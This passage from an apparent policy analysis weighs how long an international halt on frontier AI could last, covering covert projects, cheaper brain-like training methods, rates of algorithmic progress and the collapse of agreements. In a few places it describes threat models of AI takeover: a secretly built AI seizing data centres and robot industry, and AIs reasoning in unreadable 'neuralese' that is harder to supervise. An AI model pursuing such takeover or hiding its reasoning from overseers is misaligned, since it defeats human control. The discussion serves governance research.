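Kokotajlo imagined how this might look in 2040. The world has learned to live without advanced computers, and negotiations over how to restart AI safely are going nowhere. Meanwhile, a covert project has made one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. A halt that began in 2030 would therefore fail in the mid-to-late 2040s, so even Kokotajlo's example of failure has the controls lasting around 15 years.

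The commenter was less afraid of covert projects. Perhaps neither superpower would want to attempt one in a world frightened enough to destroy its chip factories, and nobody else seemed able to hide 100,000 chips. The commenter thought espionage was more than 70 per cent likely to expose such a project and other states would then probably bomb it. Even a successful project would have few chips and robots with which to use its new AI. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could try to take over the enormous data centres and robot industry that already existed. Kokotajlo said it was not obvious which world would be safer, even though the team has a model of covert projects meant for situations like this.

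In Kokotajlo's story, research reduces the compute needed for a given capability by one or two orders of magnitude in ten years. That is a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 a year, compared with MIRI's threefold. If research everywhere else were no faster, a small actor with 16 H100s would need between 13 and 27 years to close the 500-fold gap in the earlier example, instead of 5.7. That is close to the range claimed for Plan A*. But the rate is part of a story Kokotajlo used to illustrate a danger, not a result he reported.

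## The case that a cheaper training method would defeat chip limits

All the estimates so far assume that the compute needed for dangerous AI falls gradually, by threefold a year or, as in Kokotajlo's story, by tenfold or a hundredfold in a decade. A more pessimistic view is that a single discovery could make dangerous AI possible on a small cluster almost at once. The length of a halt would then depend mostly on how long that discovery took, and very little on how many chips inspectors had found.

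### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the fullest case that a training method that needs less compute would defeat chip limits. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much compute companies give them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different, still undiscovered learning algorithm that is closer to the one in the human brain.

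Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with almost no knowledge. The design has to be fairly simple, because it fits in the human genome. Yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for.

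Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch. He also says that training would take 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, and he considers clusters of that size "all-but-impossible to track or govern". MIRI's draft would not require owners to declare clusters that small. On MIRI's hardware settings, ten H100s would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 23 days.

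Once the method is known, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train superintelligence. Knowing where all the giant data centres were and what code they ran would help governments only slightly. He also expects little warning, because he thinks going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time.

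This last claim is unusual, since language models needed years of work by thousands of people. Byrnes defends it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018. If so, researchers came close to the method's limits fairly early, and they might do the same with a new method. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy is not very strong evidence.

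Byrnes expects the new method to arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, but adds that nobody really knows. A halt that began in 2027 would then last about three to 23 years. His view therefore allows for a long halt, but chip limits would not be the main reason it lasted.

### A human lifetime in FLOP

The argument doesn't depend on Byrnes's guess about gaming cards. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* gives a central estimate of about 10^15 operations a second. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a human lifetime of learning comes to about 10^24 FLOP.

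This is also the level at which MIRI's draft bans training runs, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, can reach it in about two years. An actor who knew how to train an AI as efficiently as a person learns could therefore do so on an unmonitored cluster.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same figure for human learning to estimate how inefficient AI training might be. It assumes that developers use 10^28 FLOP to train an AI that can fully automate AI research, and that this AI matches a human expert when both think with the same amount of compute. Its training would then be about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought calls this a "very toy calculation" and gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

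At threefold progress a year, ordinary research would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in 8.4 years. At the slowest rate in Kokotajlo's story, it would take 40 years. A new learning method could close the gap in one step, but that step would have to equal between four and five discoveries as valuable as the transformer, if the transformer was worth a factor of 7.2.

AI training could also become more efficient than human learning. Forethought guesses that the further gain could be four to ten orders of magnitude, partly because people spend so little of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research. This is an estimate of how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute, so it does not mean that someone could train a human-level AI with a ten-thousandth of the compute of a human lifetime.

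### What the brain comparison leaves out

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes quotes Carlsmith's estimates that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals pass through the brain's synapses each second and that each is worth between 1 and 100 FLOP. Combining the extremes gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The table applies this range to MIRI's hardware settings, with an H100 at three to ten times the computing power of a home computer.

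| Basis for the estimate | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's lowest inputs | 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 1 to 3 years |
| Byrnes's comparison with GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 15 days | 2 to 6 years |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 96 to 320 years |
| Carlsmith's highest inputs | 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | about 10,000 to 30,000 years |
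| Forethought's AI researcher, without the new method | 10^28 FLOP | 20,000 years | over a million years |

At the central estimate, a home computer would be far too slow, so chip limits could retain some value if inspectors could find small clusters. At the low end, the limits would be nearly useless. Byrnes favours the low end and thinks 10^14 operations a second is more than enough to match the brain. One reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only in dense arithmetic, where nearly every number matters. The reader noted that only a small share of the brain's connections are active at any moment. If so, a card imitating the brain would run well below its rated speed, and all the times in the table would be too short.

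The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If much of human ability comes from that inheritance, AI developers would need to replace it. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error. Even if he is wrong, evolution's contribution mainly affects how long the discovery takes. Once somebody found a good design and published it, others could copy it without repeating the search.

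Going from human-level AI to superintelligence may also take much more compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, estimated in a reply to Byrnes's post that a game-playing system like AlphaZero needs about 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. If the same held for general intelligence, an actor with 16 H100s and a method as efficient as the brain would still need another three to five years of threefold annual gains to reach superintelligence. Byrnes expects this step to be much easier, because developers could enlarge the artificial brain, speed it up and make copies that share what they learn.

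### Would brain-like learning be cheap?

People seem to learn from far less data than AI systems do. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). This gap could mean that the brain has a much better algorithm and that this algorithm would also save compute, but it doesn't establish either claim.

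*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most methods of learning from less data use more compute. EfficientZero V2, for example, beats the average human score on a set of Atari games after only two hours of play, but it uses extra compute to plan ahead in an internal model of the game and to train repeatedly on its past moves. The human brain's size may also help it learn from less data, because larger networks generally need fewer examples. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos. The post concludes that training a human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best consumer graphics card can supply, and that governments could therefore still control it through chips.

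Byrnes replied that he bases his view that training could need little compute more on his estimate of how much computing the brain does than on data efficiency. He also pointed out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else despite receiving much less sensory data.

The post's lower bound of a thousand consumer cards is not very reassuring for a halt. By MIRI's conversion, that many cards equal 100 to 333 H100s, or 6 to 21 times the cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Threefold annual progress would close that gap in under three years. The case for chip control would be much stronger if the true requirement were several orders of magnitude above this minimum.

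Greenblatt objects mainly to the timing, because he expects early versions of a new method to be inefficient and to work first on very large clusters. Somebody would probably use the method on such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thinks the slow part would be improving the method from perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take 6.3 years.

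A halt would change this sequence, because nobody could legally try the inefficient version on a giant cluster. That should delay the method's development and make its promise harder to recognise. But it would also remove the warning that Greenblatt expects. If researchers kept improving the method on small machines, the first impressive demonstration might come only after the method needed so little compute that many people could copy it.

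### Leaving ideas free to spread

One critic of *AI 2040* used Byrnes's argument against the scenario's policy of publishing all research. The critic said the scenario mostly regulates what people do with large clusters, while leaving researchers free to find and share an algorithm that would make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. *AI 2040* acknowledges that a new paradigm would go straight to any covert projects and that nobody could undo this. It relies on the plan's brakes on algorithmic research to make such discoveries less likely.

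The critic wanted governments to restrict who could teach and publish advanced learning algorithms, as the United States has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Researchers would need security clearances, and American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo was open to a stricter plan if there were political will for it, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant asked what would happen after a discovery, since both governments would know the algorithm and either could run it secretly. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

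Byrnes doubts that governments would restrict this kind of research at all. Much of it is people experimenting with small models and posting the results online. He mentions an earlier American attempt to control the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and the courts struck down the controls as unconstitutional.

### How far a low base rate can carry a forecast

The usual reply to Byrnes is that such discoveries are rare. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one defender of the scenario said that dramatic improvements in AI design that work with far less compute than the frontier seem to have seldom happened. People have long been able to think about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The defender would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on the search, or if advances in neuroscience made it easier.

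Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. They show that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for years, but he picked them because they were exceptions, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

A better reason to discount the past failures is that earlier researchers could not have afforded to test a brain-like algorithm at full scale, even if they had thought of the right one. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human lifetime of learning at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and estimated that a training run of that size cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. On these grounds alone, the commenter would still put the chance of human-level AI within ten years no higher than about 25 per cent.

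Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and its results depend heavily on the length of the record. After 50 years of failure, it gives a 28 per cent chance of success within the next 20 years and 37 per cent within 30. Counting only from 2012, when deep learning began to take over the field, raises the chances to 57 and 67 per cent. The rule treats every year alike and uses no information about neuroscience or computers, so these figures mostly show that a few decades of failure can establish little.

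We could be 90 per cent confident that no such discovery would end a halt within 30 years only if the yearly chance of one were below about 0.35 per cent. The record cannot establish a rate that low, because even if the true chance were 2 per cent a year, researchers would have about a one-in-three chance of going 50 years without success. At that rate, the chance of a discovery in the next 30 years would be 45 per cent. The base rate is therefore a fairly good reason to expect a halt to survive its first five years, but a poor reason to expect it to last 30.

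The rate of progress might also change during a halt. Many past gains were larger at greater scale, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as weak evidence against projecting past progress forward. Researchers made those gains while compute was growing quickly, and a chip shortage would give them more reason to look for methods that need few chips. A ban on research into new paradigms would slow that search if governments could enforce it.

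Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools in the search for a new paradigm. If they could instead do much of the searching themselves, the decades in which humans have failed to find one would be a poor guide to how long the search will take. MIRI's draft would let people keep using the models that existed when the halt began, so those models would still be available for the search.

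## The case that the agreement would fail before the technology caught up

The AI Futures Project thinks its own deal is more likely to fail because governments withdraw or stop enforcing it than because a covert project succeeds. If the same is true of a halt, better chip controls would add less time than the technical estimates suggest.

### A 50 per cent chance of failure in ten years

The AI Futures Project estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal in *AI 2040* dissolves or degrades significantly by 2040, and a chance of about 10 per cent that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected by then. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of the scenario accepts the first estimate but puts the risk from covert projects at around 20 per cent, which includes projects on course to overtake the deal. The co-author expects a breakdown to turn out slightly better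 than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3, but considers breakdown the bigger risk because it is much more likely.

The 50 per cent estimate is conditional on governments signing the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. The estimate also covers more than outright collapse. A weakened deal could count as a failure even if it still delayed dangerous training.

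Friedman argues that a shared fear of the same danger would not settle which country stays ahead. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which is likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Much of this is a reason to doubt that the two countries would ever sign, and is weaker evidence about how long they would comply. On durability, Friedman argues that inspectors can detect violations but can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal as its leaders and relative power change. A deal that took effect in 2030 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections to reach 2040.

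The AI Futures Project also drew on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and AI companies. These games can expose weaknesses in a deal, but the results depend on the players. A participant in one AI game thought China could have been played more boldly. The AI Futures Project wants a more serious study of how often agreements decline, and warns that Plan A would be much bigger than its historical precedents.

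If the risk were the same every year, a 50 per cent chance of failure within ten years would mean a chance of about 6.7 per cent each year. The table combines that rate with several estimates of when the technology would catch up.

| When the technology catches up | Chance the agreement lasts that long | Average time until one or the other fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 years (16 H100s, threefold annual progress) | 67% | 4.7 years |
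| 14 years (the covert project in *AI 2040*) | 38% | 9.0 years |
| 25 years (MIRI's chip limits and research ban both work) | 18% | 11.9 years |
| Never | – | 14.4 years |

Raising the technical limit from 5.7 to 25 years would add only about seven years to the average halt, because most agreements would fail before year 25. The actual risk of failure would probably vary over time. It might be highest at the start, while inspectors were still learning their job, or rise later as inspections became more intrusive.

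### How long a full shutdown might last

The 50 per cent figure applies to Plan A, not to a full halt, which the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S". Plan S would stop all progress in frontier AI capabilities for at least a few years. Its supporters disagree about what should allow development to resume. The options include progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, enhanced human intelligence and uploads (computer emulations of human minds).

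*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's view that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. "Plausibly" is not a probability, so it is hard to tell whether the project considers Plan S less durable than Plan A. It may be less durable, because Plan A would pay people a growing dividend from an economy that uses better AI, while under a halt they would give up those gains for a safety benefit they could not see.

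The summary also quotes an argument that any deal can be expected to end, because the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. That precedent supports the claim that a halt would not last forever, but thirty years is three times as long as the project expects Plan S to last.

The AI Futures Project favours Plan A over Plan S because it thinks that the deal is unstable and that better AIs would help with alignment research. It would favour Plan S if the deal were stable and training more capable AIs early did little for safety. A member of the project nevertheless told a critic that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

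The co-author's estimates show how much depends on the second judgement. The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after ten well-managed years of Plan A, 50 per cent after ten years of harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the first two assume that the slowdown lasts the full ten years. The co-author warns that a pause that starts too early or is badly run could leave the world worse off than before, with less political will for another attempt and more chips for a race.

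### What builds up during a pause

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), Tom Davidson works out how much the extra chips would speed up a software-driven intelligence explosion, or takeoff, if the deal collapsed.

Davidson starts with the AI Futures Project's forecast that the world's stock of compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is roughly a 100-fold increase over three years. Growth at that rate for one more year, then at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for six years, would bring roughly another 100-fold increase by 2040. He then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the takeoff about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the takeoff would be about 25 (5²) times faster than without the agreement. If it broke down in 2040, the takeoff would be about 600 (5⁴) times faster. A takeoff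 that would have lasted a year without the agreement would then last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The result for 2040 is very sensitive to the fivefold assumption, because the calculation applies it four times. The AI Futures Project estimates a sixfold slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute. Applying that estimate in reverse gives a takeoff about 1,300 times faster in 2040, and its 80 per cent interval gives a range of 150 to 4,100 times. The rule may also not hold over so large a range, because some research steps have to follow one another however many chips are available. A takeoff lasting hours is therefore much less certain than one lasting weeks.

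Algorithms would accumulate too, because companies would publish even the methods that governments considered too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could then adopt all of them almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to join a race. Davidson thinks this would make the deal less stable, since a government that feared a rival's secret takeoff would be tempted to start its own first. If he is right, the yearly risk of failure would rise as the pause went on.

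The harm from a faster takeoff depends on how dangerous the original race was. Davidson notes that if the race was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a takeoff 100 times faster could not be much worse. But if the risk was 10 per cent because a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven takeoff, the extra chips could greatly increase it. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger, and gives more weight to how much people know about aligning AIs. On that view, ten years of good alignment research could make a very fast takeoff safer than a slow one in 2030.

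A full halt would avoid the growth in hardware if it also stopped the production of AI chips, but algorithms could still improve. If research continued to make training three times as efficient each year, training would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and anyone who seized the supervised data centres after a collapse could use all of that gain. If MIRI's chip limits and research ban both worked as well as it hopes, the gain would be about 11-fold. Research restrictions would therefore limit the damage from a collapse as well as delay small actors.

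### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson's alternative to Plan A is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. It resembles Plan A*, but his main reason for it is that it would leave less hardware to misuse if the deal failed. It would also be easier to reverse, because governments could build more compute if they later decided they needed it, whereas a government that had spent ten years building data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them.

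Limiting compute might make AIs harder to supervise. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text, but those with less might have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Davidson thinks developers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, but would like them to have safer AIs to help when they do.

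The other drawback is that software leaks to covert projects much more easily than chips do. The co-author's estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assume that half of all progress under the deal comes from algorithms and data and half from larger training runs. By these estimates, a covert project could use 38 per cent of the total progress if companies published all their research, 24 per cent if only selected auditors and researchers could see it, and 7 per cent if those people were almost completely cut off from the outside world.

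If nearly all progress came from software instead, the same rates of leakage would raise these figures to about 67, 47 and 14 per cent. So Davidson's alternative could nearly double what covert projects gain from the legal ones. He suggests reducing this leakage with better security and by favouring algorithms that work only with a lot of compute, or that run badly on other hardware. He is unsure whether his alternative is safer overall but leans towards trying it first.

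A full halt would largely avoid this leak. The co-author's objection is that legal projects would not be making safer AIs.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

To address the accumulation of chips, the AI Futures Project proposes destroying the new ones if the deal fails. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought explains that American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes kill switches controlled by the rival country.

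If either side tried to seize the chips, their owner would destroy them. Both countries would then rely on smaller stocks kept in "cold storage", in roughly the proportions they held before the deal. The co-author hopes both would accept this outcome, since neither would gain from a breakdown and they would not have to fight over the data centres.

The first of Davidson's three doubts is whether either country would notice a violation in time. Inspectors who needed several days might be too late if a takeoff took a week, and the inspection system would have to be reliable even against a government trying hard to defeat it.

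He also doubts that the other country could act quickly enough, since the violator might have prepared to defend its data centres. Enforcement gets harder once a third power has enough chips to matter. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, Washington would have to trust Beijing to destroy the ones China could reach, and China and Europe could instead break the deal together.

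Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to destroy the chips. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing the side that broke the deal. If the United States broke it, China could leave the American data centres alone and join the race, or destroy them and lose its own in retaliation. Destroying them would also leave China with a smaller share of the world's compute. In *AI 2040*, China holds 20 per cent in 2040 and America 35, but their shares of the cold-storage stocks would be 8 and 80 per cent.

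To prevent quick rebuilding, the two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would address the risk that governments would be unwilling to do it, but it would make a false alarm far more dangerous. Friedman already fears that such vulnerable data centres would encourage pre-emptive attacks, sabotage and hasty destruction.

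### Ending a halt on purpose

Supporters of a halt reply that a longer pause doesn't have to end in a sudden race. A governing body could adjust the rules as evidence came in, and gradually bring chips back into use once it was safe. The AI Futures Project largely agrees that this would be the best way to run Plan S. In the passages quoted by *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it recommends a version in which the world first stops making frontier AIs more capable, then resumes after several years of planning.

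The 50 per cent estimate counts breakdowns and serious declines as failures, but not halts that governments lift on purpose, however short. It therefore does not measure how long governments would want a halt to last. At the yearly risk it implies, a plan that needed a five-year halt would have a 71 per cent chance of getting one, while a plan that needed 30 years would have a chance of about one in eight.

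Whether a halt could last long enough therefore depends partly on what it is waiting for. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years. Enhancing a small group might take less time, but the member worried that some of that group would use their abilities to build superintelligence faster.

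If a halt began by dismantling the chip industry, it could in effect continue after its treaty ended, because governments could negotiate a new treaty while the industry rebuilt.

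## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The technical estimates in the preceding sections all depend on *a*, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites values from 3 to 60, but the ends of that range measure different things. The low end describes developers' improvements to the main stage of language-model training between 2012 and 2023, while the high end describes how quickly developers have recently matched capabilities that others had already reached.

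### Threefold a year from 2012 to 2023

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author is Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Using data on 231 language models, Ho and colleagues estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

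Those models differed in size and training data as well as in date, so a direct comparison would not work. The researchers started instead from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the other two quantities:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, and A, B, α and β are constants. *Algorithmic progress in language models* then replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a somewhat larger model from 2019 trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates together give the growth in effective compute.

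In the best fit, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho's later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a much wider interval after an update to the data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

The weakest assumption is that everyone's methods are equally good in any given year. Some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and if they also have more compute, the fit can attribute the effects of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

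Studies of image recognition found broadly similar rates. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study put the rate at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that such results depend on the performance target. Progress looks slow if the target is easy, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute, and very fast if the target is hard, because the old method might need an enormous amount. The same problem affects measurements on language models.

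### Up to sixtyfold when catching up

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Scher measured catch-up progress directly. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of a dozen score levels, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast the minimum was falling.

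The twelve lines gave rates from 2.1-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16. An average weighted towards the levels with better data came to 57, which Scher rounded to 60. After also considering other research, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The 60 in Barnett's range is therefore the top of Scher's main results and three times his best guess.

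As a check, Scher compared two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed for a given capability falls at least 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute per answer than the older, larger one, which offsets some of the saving in training.

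One critic in the online discussion thought the wide spread of results showed that the method was unreliable. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, one score level gave a rate above 10^16 a year. Some of these extremes arise because the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute, a gap too large to be explained by a week of algorithmic progress. The median is safer to use than the weighted average. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

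Other biases would also affect the median. The method selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated tends to determine the trend. Developers may also train recent models specifically for the benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. The index includes tasks that require software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to use in 2023, so it makes old models look worse than they did at the time.

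The critic nevertheless agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. Both participants forecast how far the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall after a year. Scher's central forecast was a 20-fold fall and the critic's was about 13-fold, with the caveat that this measure probably exaggerates real catch-up progress.

### Why followers move faster

Progress at the frontier, meaning how much more capable the leading models become through better methods rather than extra compute, is harder to observe than catch-up progress. To measure it directly, somebody would have to train a model with old methods and today's compute, which would be expensive and produce an obsolete model.

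A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can often read how someone else achieved it. They can also use distillation to train a model to imitate the finished one. An early example, DistilBERT, was a small copy of Google's BERT that kept 97 per cent of the original's performance and took 3 per cent of the compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, and most estimates of training compute also leave out the model being imitated.

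Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but not the compute needed to reach a new one. Epoch AI notes that if no model has been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation cannot get more capability out of 10^25 FLOP than models already have. During a halt, small actors could still distill from the many existing models, but they would have no teacher model better than the best one trained before the halt.

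Better training data also helps followers, and its benefits do not always depend on a stronger model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained each combination from scratch, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. For the same score on a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while moving to the newer model design reduced it only 3.7-fold.

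The two gains overlapped, so together they reduced the compute needed by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han think their experiments were too small to show some improvements, and they did not test synthetic data (text written by AI models), which the leading companies use widely. They also suspect that careful filtering matters more for small models, because large ones can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. If so, this source of progress would favour small actors. It may also run out, since most of the datasets they tested are different selections from the same stock of web pages.

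### Other recent estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models that had taken different tests on a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, and that better methods move the whole line up. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with intervals that run from 2 to 50 across families of models. A second statistical method gave a factor of 20, and a direct comparison much like Scher's gave about 10, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400.

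The main estimate depends heavily on the slope of the line, which the researchers took from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Scher considers this a worse data shortage than the one in his own method. He also objects to their exclusion of distilled models, partly because developers often do not disclose which models they distilled. This is a good objection for a study of catch-up progress, but there is more reason to exclude them from a study of the frontier.

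Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work: a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use much the same methods, so the comparison shows how far extra compute alone lengthens the time horizon. Attributing the rest of the historical growth to better methods implies that the compute needed for a given time horizon falls about 3.5-fold a year. The interval runs from about 2-fold to 40-fold, and two families are not much evidence that the same relationship holds everywhere.

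None of these estimates fully captures post-training, which accounts for much recent progress. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, raised some science and mathematics scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to establish a yearly rate. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes post-training into account and puts the fall in compute needed at tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

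Ho has doubts about this figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almsix years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better data could explain some of the gain, and so could methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates to get a lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to a measure of how efficiently finished models run, because Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The average is therefore less suitable for analyzing a halt, where the question is what a small cluster could train.

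### The 13-fold fall in the price of a benchmark score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. This more recent figure is easy to confuse with *a*. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to get a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a 75 per cent score on a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could achieve it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about four hundredths of a cent.

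The cost of running a finished model falls when chips get cheaper, when competition forces companies to accept lower margins, and when developers find ways to produce each answer with less computation. Only the last of these is algorithmic progress, and it concerns inference, not training.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a threefold annual gain in inference efficiency. On the science test that Roodman and Bye use as an example, the gain was 3.2-fold, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

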